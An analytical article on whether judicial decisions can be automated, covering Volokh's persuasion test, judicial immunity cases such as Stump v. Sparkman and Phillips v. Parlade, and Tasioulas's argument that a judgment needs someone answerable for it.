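# Limits on automating judicial decisions: responsibility and value balancing by judges

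## What judges do and what it would mean to automate it

Judicial automation is the use of machines to do some or all of the work of deciding court cases. It ranges from software that transcribes a hearing to full automation, in which a machine issues the binding decision and no human decides that case. Lawyers and computer scientists have argued about the idea since at least the 1970s. Much of the argument has been about whether a machine would make more or fewer mistakes than a human judge, and whether it would treat people fairly. A separate objection is that a judgment needs a human who bears personal responsibility for it. Another is that some cases depend on settling a conflict between values, such as free speech and reputation or safety and privacy, and that doing this properly takes human understanding.

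### The steps of a judgment

Suppose a tenant sues a landlord to get back a deposit. The judge first finds the facts, such as whether the carpet was already stained when the tenant moved in. The judge then identifies the law, say a statute that lets landlords deduct money for damage but not for fair wear and tear, along with earlier decisions on what those words cover. Next, the judge applies the law to the facts by deciding whether this stain is wear or damage. The judge gives reasons so that the parties and any higher court can understand the decision. Finally, the judge issues an order, which officials can enforce whether or not the landlord agrees.

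The steps overlap. Whether something counts as "fair wear and tear", "negligent" or "reasonable" depends partly on what happened and partly on what the law demands. The American law professor Anthony D'Amato (1977), in *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?*, pointed out that a court system can give such mixed questions either to whoever finds the facts or to whoever applies the law, so how much a machine would have to do depends partly on how the system assigns these questions.

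The order is the only step that changes what the landlord must do. A law student could find the facts, look up the statute, apply it and write out reasons as an exercise, with no effect on the landlord.

### Four degrees of automation

Judicial work can be automated to four degrees. The lowest is clerical help, in which a machine transcribes, translates or removes names from published decisions and has no part in choosing the outcome. The second is advice, in which the machine finds precedents or flags a contradiction in a witness's story, and the judge decides and writes the decision. The third is human sign-off, in which the machine proposes or drafts a decision and a human judge approves it. The fourth is full automation, in which no judge has to approve the machine's decision.

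Drafting can mean two different jobs. In *Chief Justice Robots*, Eugene Volokh (2019) imagines two versions of an "AI Staff Attorney". In version 1.0, the judge has already chosen the result and tells the machine to write it up. In version 2.0, the machine also chooses the result, and the judge reviews the draft. The two drafts could be identical, but a judge who receives one from version 2.0 has not yet decided the case.

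Full automation may or may not include a right of appeal to a human. *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* (Rebecca Crootof, 2019) describes a tiered system in which machines decide low-level cases and a human hears appeals. In D'Amato's variant, the machine scores each case and a higher court reviews the close ones as a matter of policy. An appeal matters a good deal to a litigant who uses it, but when the loser is too poor, tired or ill-informed to appeal, the machine's decision stands and no human has decided the case. A system with a right of appeal is therefore still full automation, though a milder form of it.

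The machine that most people now have in mind is a large language model, an AI system that produces text, including legal reasoning, in reply to instructions. Its developers first train it on vast amounts of text to predict each fragment from the ones before it, a process that adjusts billions of internal numbers. They then train it further to follow instructions and give useful answers. Its ability to handle contract law comes from patterns in the statutes, judgments and commentary it trained on, and from any documents a user gives it, rather than from legal rules that someone typed in. It can write a fluent opinion for either side of most disputes, but the reasons in that opinion do not necessarily describe the calculation that produced the result.

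In late 2026, courts use these models mostly at the lower degrees of automation. Judges and their staff use them to transcribe, translate, search and summarise files, and in some places to prepare drafts that a judge checks and signs. Practice varies a lot between court systems, but almost everywhere a human judge still decides contested cases in state courts.

### The Estonian robot judge

The best-known example of full automation, Estonia's "robot judge" for small claims, never existed. Wired reported on 25 March 2019 that Estonia was designing one. The World Economic Forum's *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019) repeated the story, with the detail that the justice ministry had officially asked the country's chief data officer, Ott Velsberg, to design the system. Scholars did the same, including Crootof, who opens her article by presenting the story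 as fact, with its €7,000 ceiling on claims and appeal to a human judge.

The Estonian Ministry of Justice, in *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022), called the Wired article "misleading" and wrote that there had been no such project "or even an ambition" for one in the Estonian public sector. At the time, the ministry was developing two machine-learning tools for clerical work in the courts, one to transcribe hearings and one to anonymise decisions.

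The ministry did have a larger plan, which may explain some of the confusion. Estonia has an order for payment procedure, a simple way to collect debts in a few fixed steps. One courthouse department handles the whole procedure, and about half of the country's civil cases go through that department. Software already generated the documents, sent them out and tracked the deadlines while court officials ran the process, and the ministry thought the whole procedure could become automatic in future. Issuing binding payment orders without human involvement would count as full automation, but of work that involves very little judging compared with hearing both sides of a contract dispute and deciding who wins.

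### Weizenbaum, McCarthy and D'Amato

In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning a patient's statements back into questions. Some psychiatrists saw it as the beginning of automatic therapy. This appalled him, and in 1976 he published *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a book about tasks that computers should not be given. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, wrote a hostile review.

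Later accounts include judges in Weizenbaum's argument. The Attic's *Joe and Eliza*, a popular retelling, says he called the idea of a computer as judge, therapist or teacher "a monstrous obscenity", and a lecture slide from the University of St Andrews, *What computers shouldn't do*, lists law cases among the decisions he wanted to keep from computers. But in the replies the two men exchanged in April 1976, the disputed example is psychotherapy, and neither man mentions courts.

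The disagreement still applies to courts. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) insisted that he had set no limit on how intelligent a computer could become. He argued that a computer gets its knowledge from a different experience of the world, so its intelligence must stay alien to ours over a certain range of human affairs. He also feared that patients of a machine therapist would come to see themselves as objects. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) denied that different experience rules out understanding, noting that people who are deaf, mute and blind develop a view of the world surprisingly like everyone else's. The example shows that a mind can do without much sensory input, but it is less effective against Weizenbaum's argument than it seems, because those people still have bodies and families and fear death.

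Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, summarized the book's argument as two premises and a conclusion. The first premise is that it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons. The second is that computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore the parts of human experience that no language can describe. The conclusion is that it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding human problems and empathizing with them. Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, doubted that the first premise was easy to apply, since we sometimes want institutions to treat us as anonymous, as when we vote. Courts are an awkward case because a litigant wants the judge to ignore her accent and her bank balance but also to understand what losing her house would mean to her.

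D'Amato took up the question for courts a year later, as an experiment in legal theory. He began with two assumptions that he called bold. The first was that legal theorists had made the law completely determinable, so that existing law answered even the hardest case. The second was that a computer would eliminate human discretion. He then asked what we would lose, and whether "human judgment" was just a polite name for arbitrariness, discretion or bias.

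D'Amato proposed a statistical machine. A team of lawyers would read every reported case in a jurisdiction, enter the facts that mattered to the court and record who won, with +1 for the plaintiff and −1 for the defendant. Given the facts of a new case, the computer would produce a score using multiple regression, a standard method for estimating how much each of many factors contributes to a result. A score of 0.9 would mean that the law strongly favored the plaintiff, and −0.02 that the defendant had barely won. People would still find the facts, because D'Amato foresaw no computer that could tell whether a witness's story was true. He suggested that a court review every case with a score between −0.05 and 0.05.

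He thought the best place to begin would be with questions that come before the merits (procedure, jurisdiction, and which state's law applies), and the worst would be criminal cases. Parties spend heavily on these preliminary questions, often because the side with the weaker case wants to wear the other down. He had argued against Weizenbaum that most people cannot afford a therapist, so their real alternative to the computer is no therapy at all. He conceded that this argument does not apply directly to judges, because litigants do not pay them. The savings would have to come from lawyers' fees and court time.

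D'Amato acknowledged that automation would freeze the case law, because every new decision would merely reflect the old ones and legislatures would have to make any changes. One of his own examples shows what would be lost. In *Wilcox v. Wilcox* (1965), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin overturned a long line of precedents that applied the law of the place where an accident happened. It applied Wisconsin law to a crash in Nebraska because of Wisconsin's public policy. No regression on the earlier cases would have produced that result. D'Amato recognized that public policy "is a matter of weight, not a matter of fact", so he proposed a second score for how well a result fitted known statements of public policy, which a human court could override. Strictly speaking, his assumption that the law was fully determinable should have left that court with nothing to do, but he brought humans back to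 weigh one consideration against another.

### The persuasion test

Volokh's case for machine judges rests on a competition and does not depend on the law being determinate. A machine and, say, ten human judges of average ability write opinions in the same set of cases. A panel of experts, perhaps retired judges, reads the opinions without knowing who or what wrote them. Under this persuasion test, the machine is good enough to judge if its opinions persuade the panel at least as often as the human judges' opinions do. The machine has to match the average of the judges it would replace, so a candidate for a supreme court would have to match experienced appellate judges, and a candidate for a trial court would face a lower bar.

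Volokh tests judicial opinions by whether they persuade experts, because in many cases lawyers do not agree on the correct answer and no answer key exists. An expert can still report whether an opinion led her to conclude that its result is right. Praising an opinion as well made while thinking it wrong does not count. For fact-finding, where there often is a truth of the matter, he wants a different test, using recorded testimony from cases in which the organisers know what really happened.

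To apply this criterion, the machine writes the most persuasive opinion it can for each possible result in a case, estimates how persuasive each opinion is, and hands down the result whose opinion it rates highest. This is why Volokh thinks a machine that can write winning briefs needs only one more part, to compare the drafts, before it can serve as a judge.

The test does not consider how a machine reaches its opinions, as two imagined machines illustrate. Judge Hal is programmed with the rules of law and with instructions for applying them and reconciling them when they conflict. Judge Robby does nothing that people would call following rules. It might generate millions of possible opinions and screen them with an algorithm that compares each with the binding precedents. Volokh argues that if Robby's opinions persuade the panel more often than Hal's do, we should prefer Robby, because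 the panel has found its opinions more consistent with the law, and that consistency was the reason for wanting a rule-follower. He likewise treats a judge's oath and sense of responsibility as means to good results. A large language model is much closer to Robby than to Hal, so the example is less fanciful than it was in 2019.

Volokh then argues for promoting a machine once judges almost never change its drafts. The court system could stop reviewing them, as a law firm stops reviewing a junior lawyer's drafts when it makes her a partner, perhaps after a trial run in private arbitration. He accepts that this would require constitutional amendments in the United States, and he considers hacking a more serious worry than the philosophical objections.

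The test usefully holds humans and machines to one standard, so it does not reject a machine for faults that human judges share. Its weakness is that the machine selects for the same quality that the panel measures. A program that searches for drafts a panel will accept may find the soundest opinion or merely the most persuasive one, and the test does not show which. Volokh relies on the retired judges, who have spent decades resisting skilled advocates. Their experience offers some protection, but those advocates were human and could not try nearly as many drafts as a program can.

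The panel also sees only one of the machine's opinions. If it agrees with the opinion for the plaintiff, it might have agreed just as readily with the opinion for the defendant. Before the automated version, Volokh sketches a simpler design in which a judge reads the best opinion for each possible result and then chooses. A panel that read the drafts this way would be much harder to fool.

### The two arguments

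People who accept all of this may still object to full automation on the ground of responsibility. Their objection turns on answerability, which means being the one who can rightly be asked to justify a decision and who stands behind the reasons given. It differs from liability, which is exposure to legal penalties or damages. Set out in steps, the responsibility argument is this:

1. A court's judgment binds people by force, and a judgment of that kind is legitimate only if someone has answerability for it.
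2. A machine cannot have answerability. It can produce reasons, but it cannot stand behind them.
3. Under full automation no human has answerability for the judgment in the particular case, because no human made it.
4. Therefore a fully automated judgment is not legitimate, even when it is correct.

The argument applies to a dispute over a tenant's deposit as much as to a murder trial, since both end in an order. It is not by itself an objection to using machines for clerical help or advice. Whether it applies when a human signs off on a machine's decision depends on what signing off involves. Premise 3 is probably the easiest to attack, because an opponent can say that whoever chose, tested and deployed the machine is responsible for its decisions.

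The balancing argument concerns fewer cases. Balancing means deciding a case by judging which of two conflicting values or rights matters more in the circumstances. For example, when a newspaper names a suspect who turns out to be innocent, a court must weigh the public's interest in the report against the damage to his reputation. The argument also relies on the idea of moral understanding, which means grasping why something is right or wrong well enough to apply the reasons to new cases.

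1. Some cases can be decided only by balancing.
2. Balancing properly requires moral understanding.
3. Machines do not have moral understanding.
4. Therefore machines should not decide those cases.

Crootof defends a similar view, calling AI particularly ill suited to balancing values. She argues that human judges live among the people they judge and absorb changes in social norms as they happen, whereas a machine gets its sense of context from its designers and training, perhaps in another place and years earlier. She was writing about the systems of 2019, which she described as brittle and unable to depart from their instructions when something new came up. That description fits current language models poorly, since they can discuss the particulars of almost any dispute a user describes, including one unlike anything in the case reports. If the balancing argument survives, it rests on premises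 2 and 3, as a claim about machines' understanding rather than their inflexibility.

Both arguments are separate from complaints about error or bias. Those complaints are serious, but they depend on how machines compare with human judges, and better engineering could in principle answer them. If a machine is wrong in 8% of cases and human judges are wrong in 10%, the complaint about error favours the machine. The responsibility argument would still apply in full to a machine that was never wrong about the facts or the law and had no prejudice, because nobody would answer for its judgments. A careless and bigoted human judge does meet the demand for answerability, so meeting it is far from enough to make a judgment good.

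The balancing argument is more vulnerable to progress in AI. Premise 3 is a claim about what machines are like, so a machine that acquired moral understanding would make it false. A lower error rate would not directly refute the argument, because a machine might match the results of good balancing without understanding why they are good. Weizenbaum thought that no amount of added intelligence would give machines this understanding, while McCarthy saw no reason why they should always lack it. Volokh would say that this dispute doesn't matter as long as the machine's judicial opinions are persuasive.

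## What it means to hold a judge responsible

Lawyers who write about AI in the courts often say that the human judge will remain responsible. Browning (2025), in *The Dawn of the “AI Judge”*, writes that "ultimate responsibility" will always stay with the human judge, whatever the technology. That could mean at least five things. The judge may have caused the outcome. She may be liable for it, so that the loser can sue her for damages. She may be open to discipline or removal from office. She may be answerable for the decision, so that people can rightly ask her to justify it. Or she may deserve blame, because she did something wrong and could have done otherwise.

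A judge can cause a harm, have to explain it and concede that she should have acted differently, yet owe the injured person no money. In 2023 Shermela Williams, a judge in Fulton County, Georgia, was hearing a divorce when she had the couple's 21-year-old daughter, Molly Dennis, locked in a courthouse cell for between 15 and 45 minutes. She then lectured Dennis about her "daddy issues". Dennis sued, and in July 2026 a federal judge threw out her claim against Williams, as *Embattled ex-judge beats lawsuit by woman jailed over ‘daddy issues’* (Manins, 2026) reports. The judge wrote that Williams had probably behaved in a way unbecoming of her duties, but that precedent left him no choice. Georgia's judicial watchdog had already held a misconduct hearing. Williams, who said she had detained Dennis for "shock value", testified there that with hindsight she would have handled it differently.

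Causation is the easiest of the five to establish and the least useful to the responsibility argument. The deputies who handcuffed Dennis also caused her detention, but the federal judge thought it unfair to punish them for a judge's order. A machine that issues an eviction order causes the eviction as surely as a judge does, so if causing the outcome were enough, the responsibility argument would give no reason to object to full automation.

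Responsibility in the sense of blame doesn't apply to most judgments, because most involve no fault. A judge who believes a convincing liar causes an injustice but may have done nothing wrong. She does deserve blame if she decides a case by tossing a coin, even if the right party wins. No institution has the job of assigning blame as such, though appeal courts and disciplinary bodies do so incidentally. It would be strange to reject a machine's judgment because nobody is to blame for it, since nobody is to blame for most judgments by careful humans either. A defender of human judges could at most require that the judge be someone who would deserve blame if she decided badly.

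### Why litigants cannot sue judges

Judicial immunity, the rule that protected Williams, developed alongside appeals. According to a history of the rule written by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin, losing litigants in England used to ask for the judgment to be annulled and the judge fined. Once they could appeal instead, immunity gradually became part of the common law. An early leading case, *Floyd v. Barker*, dates from 1607.

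The American rule of judicial immunity comes from *Bradley v. Fisher* (1872), where the Supreme Court reasoned that judges must be free to act on their own convictions without fearing personal consequences. In *Pierson v. Ray* (1967), the Court added that without immunity, losing litigants could hound judges with accusations of malice, which would lead to intimidation rather than fearless decisions. Nearly every contested case has a loser, and a judge who could be ruined by a lawsuit would have a reason to favour whichever side was more likely to bring one.

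In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule of judicial immunity to an extreme case. In July 1971 a mother asked Harold Stump, a judge in DeKalb County, Indiana, to approve the sterilisation of her 15-year-old daughter, Linda. The petition called Linda "somewhat retarded", although she attended public school and had moved up each year with her class. Stump signed it the same day. He held no hearing, gave Linda no notice and appointed nobody to represent her. She went into hospital believing that surgeons would remove her appendix. She married about two years later and, when she could not become pregnant, found out that she had been sterilised. She and her husband sued Stump and others.

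The Court held by five votes to three that Stump was immune. A judge loses immunity by acting in the "clear absence of all jurisdiction". *Bradley* gave the example of a probate judge, whose court handles only wills and estates, trying a criminal case. A criminal court judge who convicts someone of a crime that does not exist merely exceeds his jurisdiction and stays immune. Stump's court had general jurisdiction, and no Indiana law barred it from considering such a petition.

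Immunity also requires a judicial act. The majority asked whether Stump had performed a function that judges normally perform and whether the mother had dealt with him as a judge. It answered yes to both, since judges often approve petitions about the affairs of minors and she had come to him because of his office. Malice, error and grave procedural failings made no difference.

Justice Potter Stewart, dissenting, wrote that a judge who approved a mother's petition to lock her daughter in the attic would not be performing a judicial act just because she had asked him in his official capacity. He wanted to define a judicial act by the reasons for immunity, and he found none of them here. The case had no litigants, no possibility of appeal, and "not even the pretext of principled decisionmaking". Justice Lewis Powell joined him and stressed the lack of any other remedy. Powell reasoned that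 the public gives up lawsuits against judges on the understanding that people can protect their rights in other ways, which Stump had denied Linda. Nahmod Law (2025), a guide to civil rights litigation, likewise notes that someone harmed by a judge's ruling can ordinarily appeal.

Immunity has limits. The majority in *Stump* mentioned a justice of the peace who lost immunity after being accused of forcing a man out of the courtroom, which is a bailiff's job. The State Bar of Michigan's case summary *Till v. King* (2026) describes a suit for unlawful arrest and malicious prosecution in which a federal appeals court found it plausible that the judge's acts were nonjudicial. Immunity from damages also doesn't protect a judge from prosecution. All Rise News' *Judges don't have Trump-like criminal immunity, court finds* covers a ruling against Hannah Dugan, a Wisconsin judge who tried to avoid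 a criminal trial by claiming immunity for official acts. A judge who takes bribes can go to prison, but an American judge who decides a case wrongly, even outrageously, almost never pays damages to the person she wronged.

### Phillips v. Parlade

In 2026 a litigant tried to get around immunity by arguing that an AI had done the judging. T. Matthew Phillips, a California lawyer representing himself, sued Mari Parlade, the Nevada judge in his divorce. His evidence, according to Yona's *No Can Sue*, was an August 2023 ruling in which Parlade denied five of his motions in one document. She denied them as frivolous because they lacked a phrase that the local rules required, "MEMORANDUM OF POINTS AND AUTHORITIES". Phillips said that his motions did contain the phrase, but not in capitals. He concluded that an AI had missed it and that Parlade had never checked.

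This is weak evidence, because a hurried clerk or an ordinary text search could make the same mistake, and a large language model would usually recognise the phrase in either form. Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made*, notes that no fact in the federal decision supports the claim that Parlade relied on AI.

Phillips's legal argument, which addressed both conditions in *Stump*, was better than the evidence. He argued that if Parlade had relied wholly on AI, "without any discretionary human thought", her ruling was not a judicial act. He also argued that she had acted in the clear absence of all jurisdiction because she had delegated 100% of the decision.

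On 12 August 2026 Judge Gloria Navarro of the federal district court in Nevada dismissed the suit with prejudice, so Phillips cannot bring it again. To decide whether the act was judicial, she considered four factors: whether it is a normal judicial function, whether the events took place in the judge's chambers, whether the dispute centred on a case before the judge, and whether it arose from a confrontation with the judge in his or her official capacity. Navarro wrote that issuing a ruling is clearly a normal judicial function and that this ruling concerned Phillips's own case. He had not alleged that anything happened outside chambers, and he had cited no authority for his position on jurisdiction.

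Navarro did not decide whether Parlade had used AI, because the suit failed even if every allegation was true. For the same reason, she did not need to say whether a judge may lawfully let an AI decide a motion or whether such a ruling should stand. She left open whether the Rooker-Feldman doctrine, which prevents lower federal courts from reviewing state court judgments, also barred the suit. In Reason's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order Is Covered* (2026), Volokh points out that a litigant can still raise the objection on appeal in the state courts or in disciplinary proceedings against the judge.

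The decision follows *Stump* closely, since both courts considered the kind of act and not how much thought went into it. It fits less well with the reasons for immunity. If judges need immunity to act on their own convictions, a judge who handed everything to a machine had no convictions about the case to protect. Stewart's approach would therefore have given Phillips a stronger argument. Powell's would have helped him less, because Phillips knew about the ruling and could challenge it elsewhere, while Linda learned of hers only after the operation.

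Navarro's ruling does not bind other courts, and a better-documented case might go differently. Still, it counts against the argument that litigants need human judges so that they have someone to sue. Phillips alleged that the judge had delegated the whole decision to a machine, and on those facts the judge was no more liable than if she had made the decision herself, which is to say not liable at all.

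### Köbler and liability without a liable judge

European Union law entitles some victims of judicial error to compensation from the state rather than the judge. The leading case is the European Court of Justice's *Gerhard Köbler v Republik Österreich* (2003). Köbler, a professor at Innsbruck, applied for a salary increment that required 15 years' service at Austrian universities. He had enough years only if Austria counted his time at universities in other member states. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court asked the European Court of Justice for guidance, but withdrew the question after the European court decided a similar case. The Austrian court then misread that decision and ruled against him. No higher Austrian court could correct the mistake, so he sued Austria for damages.

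Austria, France and the United Kingdom argued that a state should never have to pay for its courts' errors, citing the finality of judgments and the independence of judges. The British government added that a legal system has to accept some errors that nobody can correct. Germany would have allowed claims only where the court's reading of the law was indefensible and the breach intentional.

The European Court of Justice's *A Member State is liable for the damage caused to an individual* (2003), a press release on the judgment, sets out three conditions for liability. The law the national court broke must be meant to give individuals rights, the breach must be sufficiently serious, and it must have directly caused the loss. For a court of last resort, "sufficiently serious" means that it manifestly broke the law. The judges answered the worry about independence by pointing out that the state,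 not the individual judge, would be liable. Köbler still lost because, although the Austrian court had got the law wrong, the European court had not yet ruled on whether a loyalty bonus could justify such a restriction, so the right answer was not obvious.

Litigants can therefore be compensated even if judges are immune. But the same arrangement would work for a machine. A state could pay for its software's manifest errors out of the same budget, and a court could decide whether an error was manifest by comparing the ruling with the law at the time. Germany's proposal would have been harder to apply, because someone would have to show that a machine broke the law intentionally, but the Court did not require intention. A tenant who loses her home because of a bad judgment may care a great deal about being compensated, but a compensation fund could meet that concern whether or not the judge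 is human.

### Discipline, impeachment and elections

Judges do bear some responsibility in that they can lose their salary or career, which can hurt as much as paying damages. In Georgia, the Judicial Qualifications Commission investigates complaints and recommends penalties to the state's Supreme Court. FOX 5 Atlanta's *DeKalb judge who jailed lawyer over court delay faces suspension* describes a case in which the commission recommended 90 days' suspension without pay for a judge who had a lawyer held in a cell for three hours after the lawyer arrived late. The judge admitted mistakes and asked for a reprimand instead.

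Judges can sometimes avoid discipline by resigning. Williams resigned in February 2026, before the court had ruled on her case, and a district attorney soon hired her as a prosecutor. In September, the justices found that she had committed several ethics violations but dismissed the charges because she had left the bench (Johnson, 2026, *Split Ga. High Court Dismisses Former Judge's Ethics Cases*). Some justices dissented because they wanted to discipline her anyway.

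Many American states also elect judges. Voters can remove a judge for any reason or none, but only when her term ends. The Georgia Supreme Court (2024) considered the case of a probate judge elected to a four-year term that began in December 2020. The commission filed its first charges in September 2021, but the final hearing began only in September 2023. Most of her term had passed by then, so discipline was not much faster than waiting for the next election.

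Federal judges are not elected, hold office for life and, according to The Washington Times (2025), face few outside checks. Congress can remove them by impeachment, in which the House of Representatives brings charges and the Senate holds the trial. The Senate removed eight judges between 1789 and 2025. Since it acquitted Justice Samuel Chase in 1805, Congress has by convention not treated an unpopular ruling as a ground for removal.

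Discipline and impeachment mostly deal with misconduct, not mistakes. A judge who misreads a statute in good faith can expect to be reversed, not suspended. Discipline and impeachment are therefore a poor basis for the responsibility argument, which is supposed to apply to every judgment, including correct ones. A court system could also withdraw a bad machine from service more easily than Georgia could discipline Williams. The threat of suspension may make a judge more careful, but it could not do the same to a machine. If that is the advantage of human judges, though, it lies in the quality of their decisions, and a machine that made fewer mistakes without such a threat would cancel it out.

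### Reasons and appeals

Judges answer for their decisions mainly by giving written reasons. A judge who publishes an opinion tells the losing party why it lost and gives a higher court reasoning to review. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary*, Tamez and Symons call judges "reason-givers" and treat this role as central to the office. They argue that an opaque AI system, or one that reduces the need for judges to explain themselves, undermines the dignity of judges and the legitimacy of the legal process. They propose using AI to support a judge's reasoning without replacing it.

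A judge usually has little to do with an appeal against her decision. Lawyers argue about her opinion, but she does not appear in court to defend it, and by custom she does not defend it in the newspapers either. If the higher court reverses, it corrects the judgment and may send the case back to her, but it imposes no penalty on her. An appeal court could examine a machine's opinion in much the same way. The existence of appeals therefore shows only that somebody must be able to correct the first decision, not that a human has to make it.

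Judges occasionally have to answer in person for their opinions. In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew opinions that contained errors such as made-up quotations. Senator Chuck Grassley, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to both of them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* (2025) recounts that an intern and a law clerk had used generative AI and the judges had not caught the fabrications. The judges themselves had to explain and apologise because the opinions were theirs. A separate problem is how much a judge's name on an opinion is worth when somebody or something else drafted it.

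Appeal courts sometimes comment on a judge's methods as well as the result. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) describes an appeal in a Texas election case whose trial judge had told the Wall Street Journal that he used AI in some of his work. The appeal judges were not sure he had used it in this case, but they repeated Grassley's warning that AI must not replace legal judgment.

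Answerability matters more for judges than for lawyers who make the same mistakes, because a judge's errors have legal force. Judge Scott Schlegel of Louisiana says in ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI* that courts punish lawyers for their errors, but when a judge makes one, "it becomes the law". In Georgia, an appeals court overturned a divorce decree because the trial judge's order relied on cases that did not exist.

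### Juries, unsigned opinions and secret votes

Juries are a serious problem for the view that a judgment is legitimate only when someone is answerable for it. An American criminal jury normally returns a verdict of "guilty" or "not guilty" without giving reasons. Jurors deliberate in private, and courts rarely let anyone question them afterwards about how they reached the verdict. *Bushell's Case* (1670) ended English judges' power to punish jurors for their verdicts. If an American jury acquits, the prosecution cannot appeal. Jurors also have no office to lose and no election to face. By most of the measures in this section, they are less responsible than any judge, yet many people regard the jury as the most legitimate part of a criminal trial.

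Chakravarti, a political theorist who studies juries, argues that jurors carry a moral weight that no AI can. They must consider the possibility of punishing an innocent person, and their doubt is part of the judgment. A verdict, in her view, symbolises a willingness to bear accountability for the punishment. She cites the legal historian James Whitman, who suggested that the rule of unanimity comforts jurors by letting twelve people share a heavy moral responsibility and "diffuse it among themselves". Whitman's point is in tension with hers, because an arrangement that spreads responsibility so that nobody has to bear much of it is an odd model of personal responsibility. A verdict is also just as valid if one juror was bored and voted with the majority to get home, although many jurors surely do agonise.

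A defender of the responsibility argument can reply that juries do not work alone, because a judge instructs them, can usually set aside a conviction that the evidence cannot support, and normally passes sentence. The European Court of Human Rights took a similar view in *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010). It accepted that juries need not give reasons, but it ruled against Belgium because the trial had not let the accused understand why the jury convicted him. This reply works for convictions but works badly for acquittals, which no judge can undo. To explain why acquittals are legitimate, the defender has to say that a jury gets its legitimacy from somewhere else, perhaps from being a sample of the community, and so has to accept that answerability is not the only source of legitimacy.

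Unsigned opinions are less of a threat to judicial responsibility. The US Supreme Court often settles emergency applications in unsigned orders with little or no explanation, and the justices do not have to reveal how they voted. The public knows who sits on the court but may not know which justices to ask for an explanation. If an unsigned opinion gives reasons, the court as a body stands behind them. Critics complain when it gives none, which suggests they think the justices owe an explanation.

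The *Köbler* judgment names the 15 judges who decided the case, but the European Court of Justice deliberates in secret and publishes no dissents, so a reader cannot tell whether they agreed. A judge who thought the reasoning entirely wrong would still share responsibility for it, because she took part in the decision under rules that bind her to the result. Standing behind a court's reasons is therefore closer to accepting a share of a decision one helped to make, and cannot require believing those reasons.

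### What the argument can rely on

Of the five senses of responsibility, only answerability could support the argument for human judges, and the philosopher John Tasioulas also bases his case on it. But the hard cases show that the argument needs a modest version of answerability. If a single named person had to explain her own vote, the European Court of Justice would fail the test along with the machine. The modest version requires that one or more people considered the particular case, had a duty to decide it according to the law and the evidence, and can rightly be criticised for failing in that duty. Jurors meet this standard even when the law protects them from having to explain themselves.

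If 15 judges can answer together for a judgment that some of them may have opposed, a supporter of full automation can ask why the officials who chose, tested and deployed a machine could not answer together for its judgments. The best reply is that each of the 15 judges heard Köbler's case and could have tried to change the result, while the officials may never have heard of the tenant whose deposit the machine awarded to her landlord. The officials can explain why they trusted the machine in general, but to explain why this tenant lost, they would have to read the file and form their own view of the case after the machine had decided it.

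## The argument that a judgment needs someone who answers for it

Suppose a machine rules against a tenant, and officials then read her file and agree with the result. She has a correct decision, written reasons and a right of appeal, so a supporter of full automation can fairly ask what she is missing. Tasioulas gives the fullest answer in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*. He argues that she lacks a judge who decided her case and can answer to her for that decision, and that this is a loss even if a judge would have ruled the same way.

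Tasioulas first made the argument in a lecture in Vienna in October 2021. He presented it again in September 2025 at the Australian Academy of Law's event *What's Wrong With AI Judges?* (2025), where Kristina Stern, an appeal judge in New South Wales, replied. He considers only machines that replace appeal judges, whose main job is to apply the law to a given set of facts. He sets aside mercy, democratic control and the power to depart from a rule that would cause an injustice. Critics often say that machines do badly on all three, and he wanted to test machines on the consistent application of the law, the value they seem best placed to serve.

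### From the rule of law to the judge

Tasioulas uses the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller's narrow idea of the rule of law. On this view, laws should be general, published in advance, forward-looking, clear, consistent with one another, possible to obey and reasonably stable, and officials should follow them. Some theorists add democracy or human rights, but that would only make the standard harder for a machine to meet.

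He thinks these requirements mainly protect what he calls rational autonomy. This is the ability to step back from desires, habits and peer pressure, weigh the reasons for and against an action, reach an overall judgment and decide to follow it. A tenant who reads the law on deposits and decides not to bother repainting a faded wall is using this ability. If the court then ignores the published rule, it defeats her planning. The argument from there to a human judge has six steps:

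1. The rule of law exists mainly to respect the rational autonomy of the people it governs.
2. Judges respect it fully only if they use their own rational autonomy, by committing themselves to the law and to a particular decision as the one the law requires.
3. A judge who makes these commitments can answer for the decision to the people it affects.
4. Being judged by someone who can answer has value in itself, even for the loser.
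5. A machine cannot make such commitments, so it cannot answer.
6. Therefore replacing the judge with a machine loses something of value, even if the machine follows the law just as well.

The second step needs the most defence, because the tenant can plan her life around any court that applies the published rules reliably, and a machine might do that better than a judge. Tasioulas replies that the tenant can predict a court in two ways. She can extrapolate from its past behaviour, as she might forecast the weather, or she can work out what the rule requires and expect the judge to be guided by it. He thinks predicting decisions by understanding the reasons that produce them has a distinctive value.

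He also appeals to reciprocity, meaning that officials and citizens recognise each other as reasoning agents. The tenant uses her reason to follow the law, and the judge uses hers to apply it. At trial, the tenant argues that she complied, and the judge shows in her reasons that she considered the argument. Tasioulas sees this as a relationship both between human beings in general and between members of one political community. He regards the jury as a way of extending it to people with no legal training.

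Neither reply rules out every machine. A simple program that applies written rules, like those researchers built in the 1980s, would actually decide by the rule, and the tenant could check each step. Tasioulas accepts that such a program might meet his concerns about explanation, but he thinks it would still lack answerability, so the argument depends mostly on what he says about commitment.

On his account, a judge commits herself at three levels. She accepts that the law gives reasons to her and to the parties, she undertakes to follow it in her decisions, and she adopts her decision in the particular case as the one the law supports. She could have held back at any of these points, so it makes sense to ask her why she went ahead. A judge who finds a law intolerable can resign, for example, and one who thinks her colleagues have misread it can dissent.

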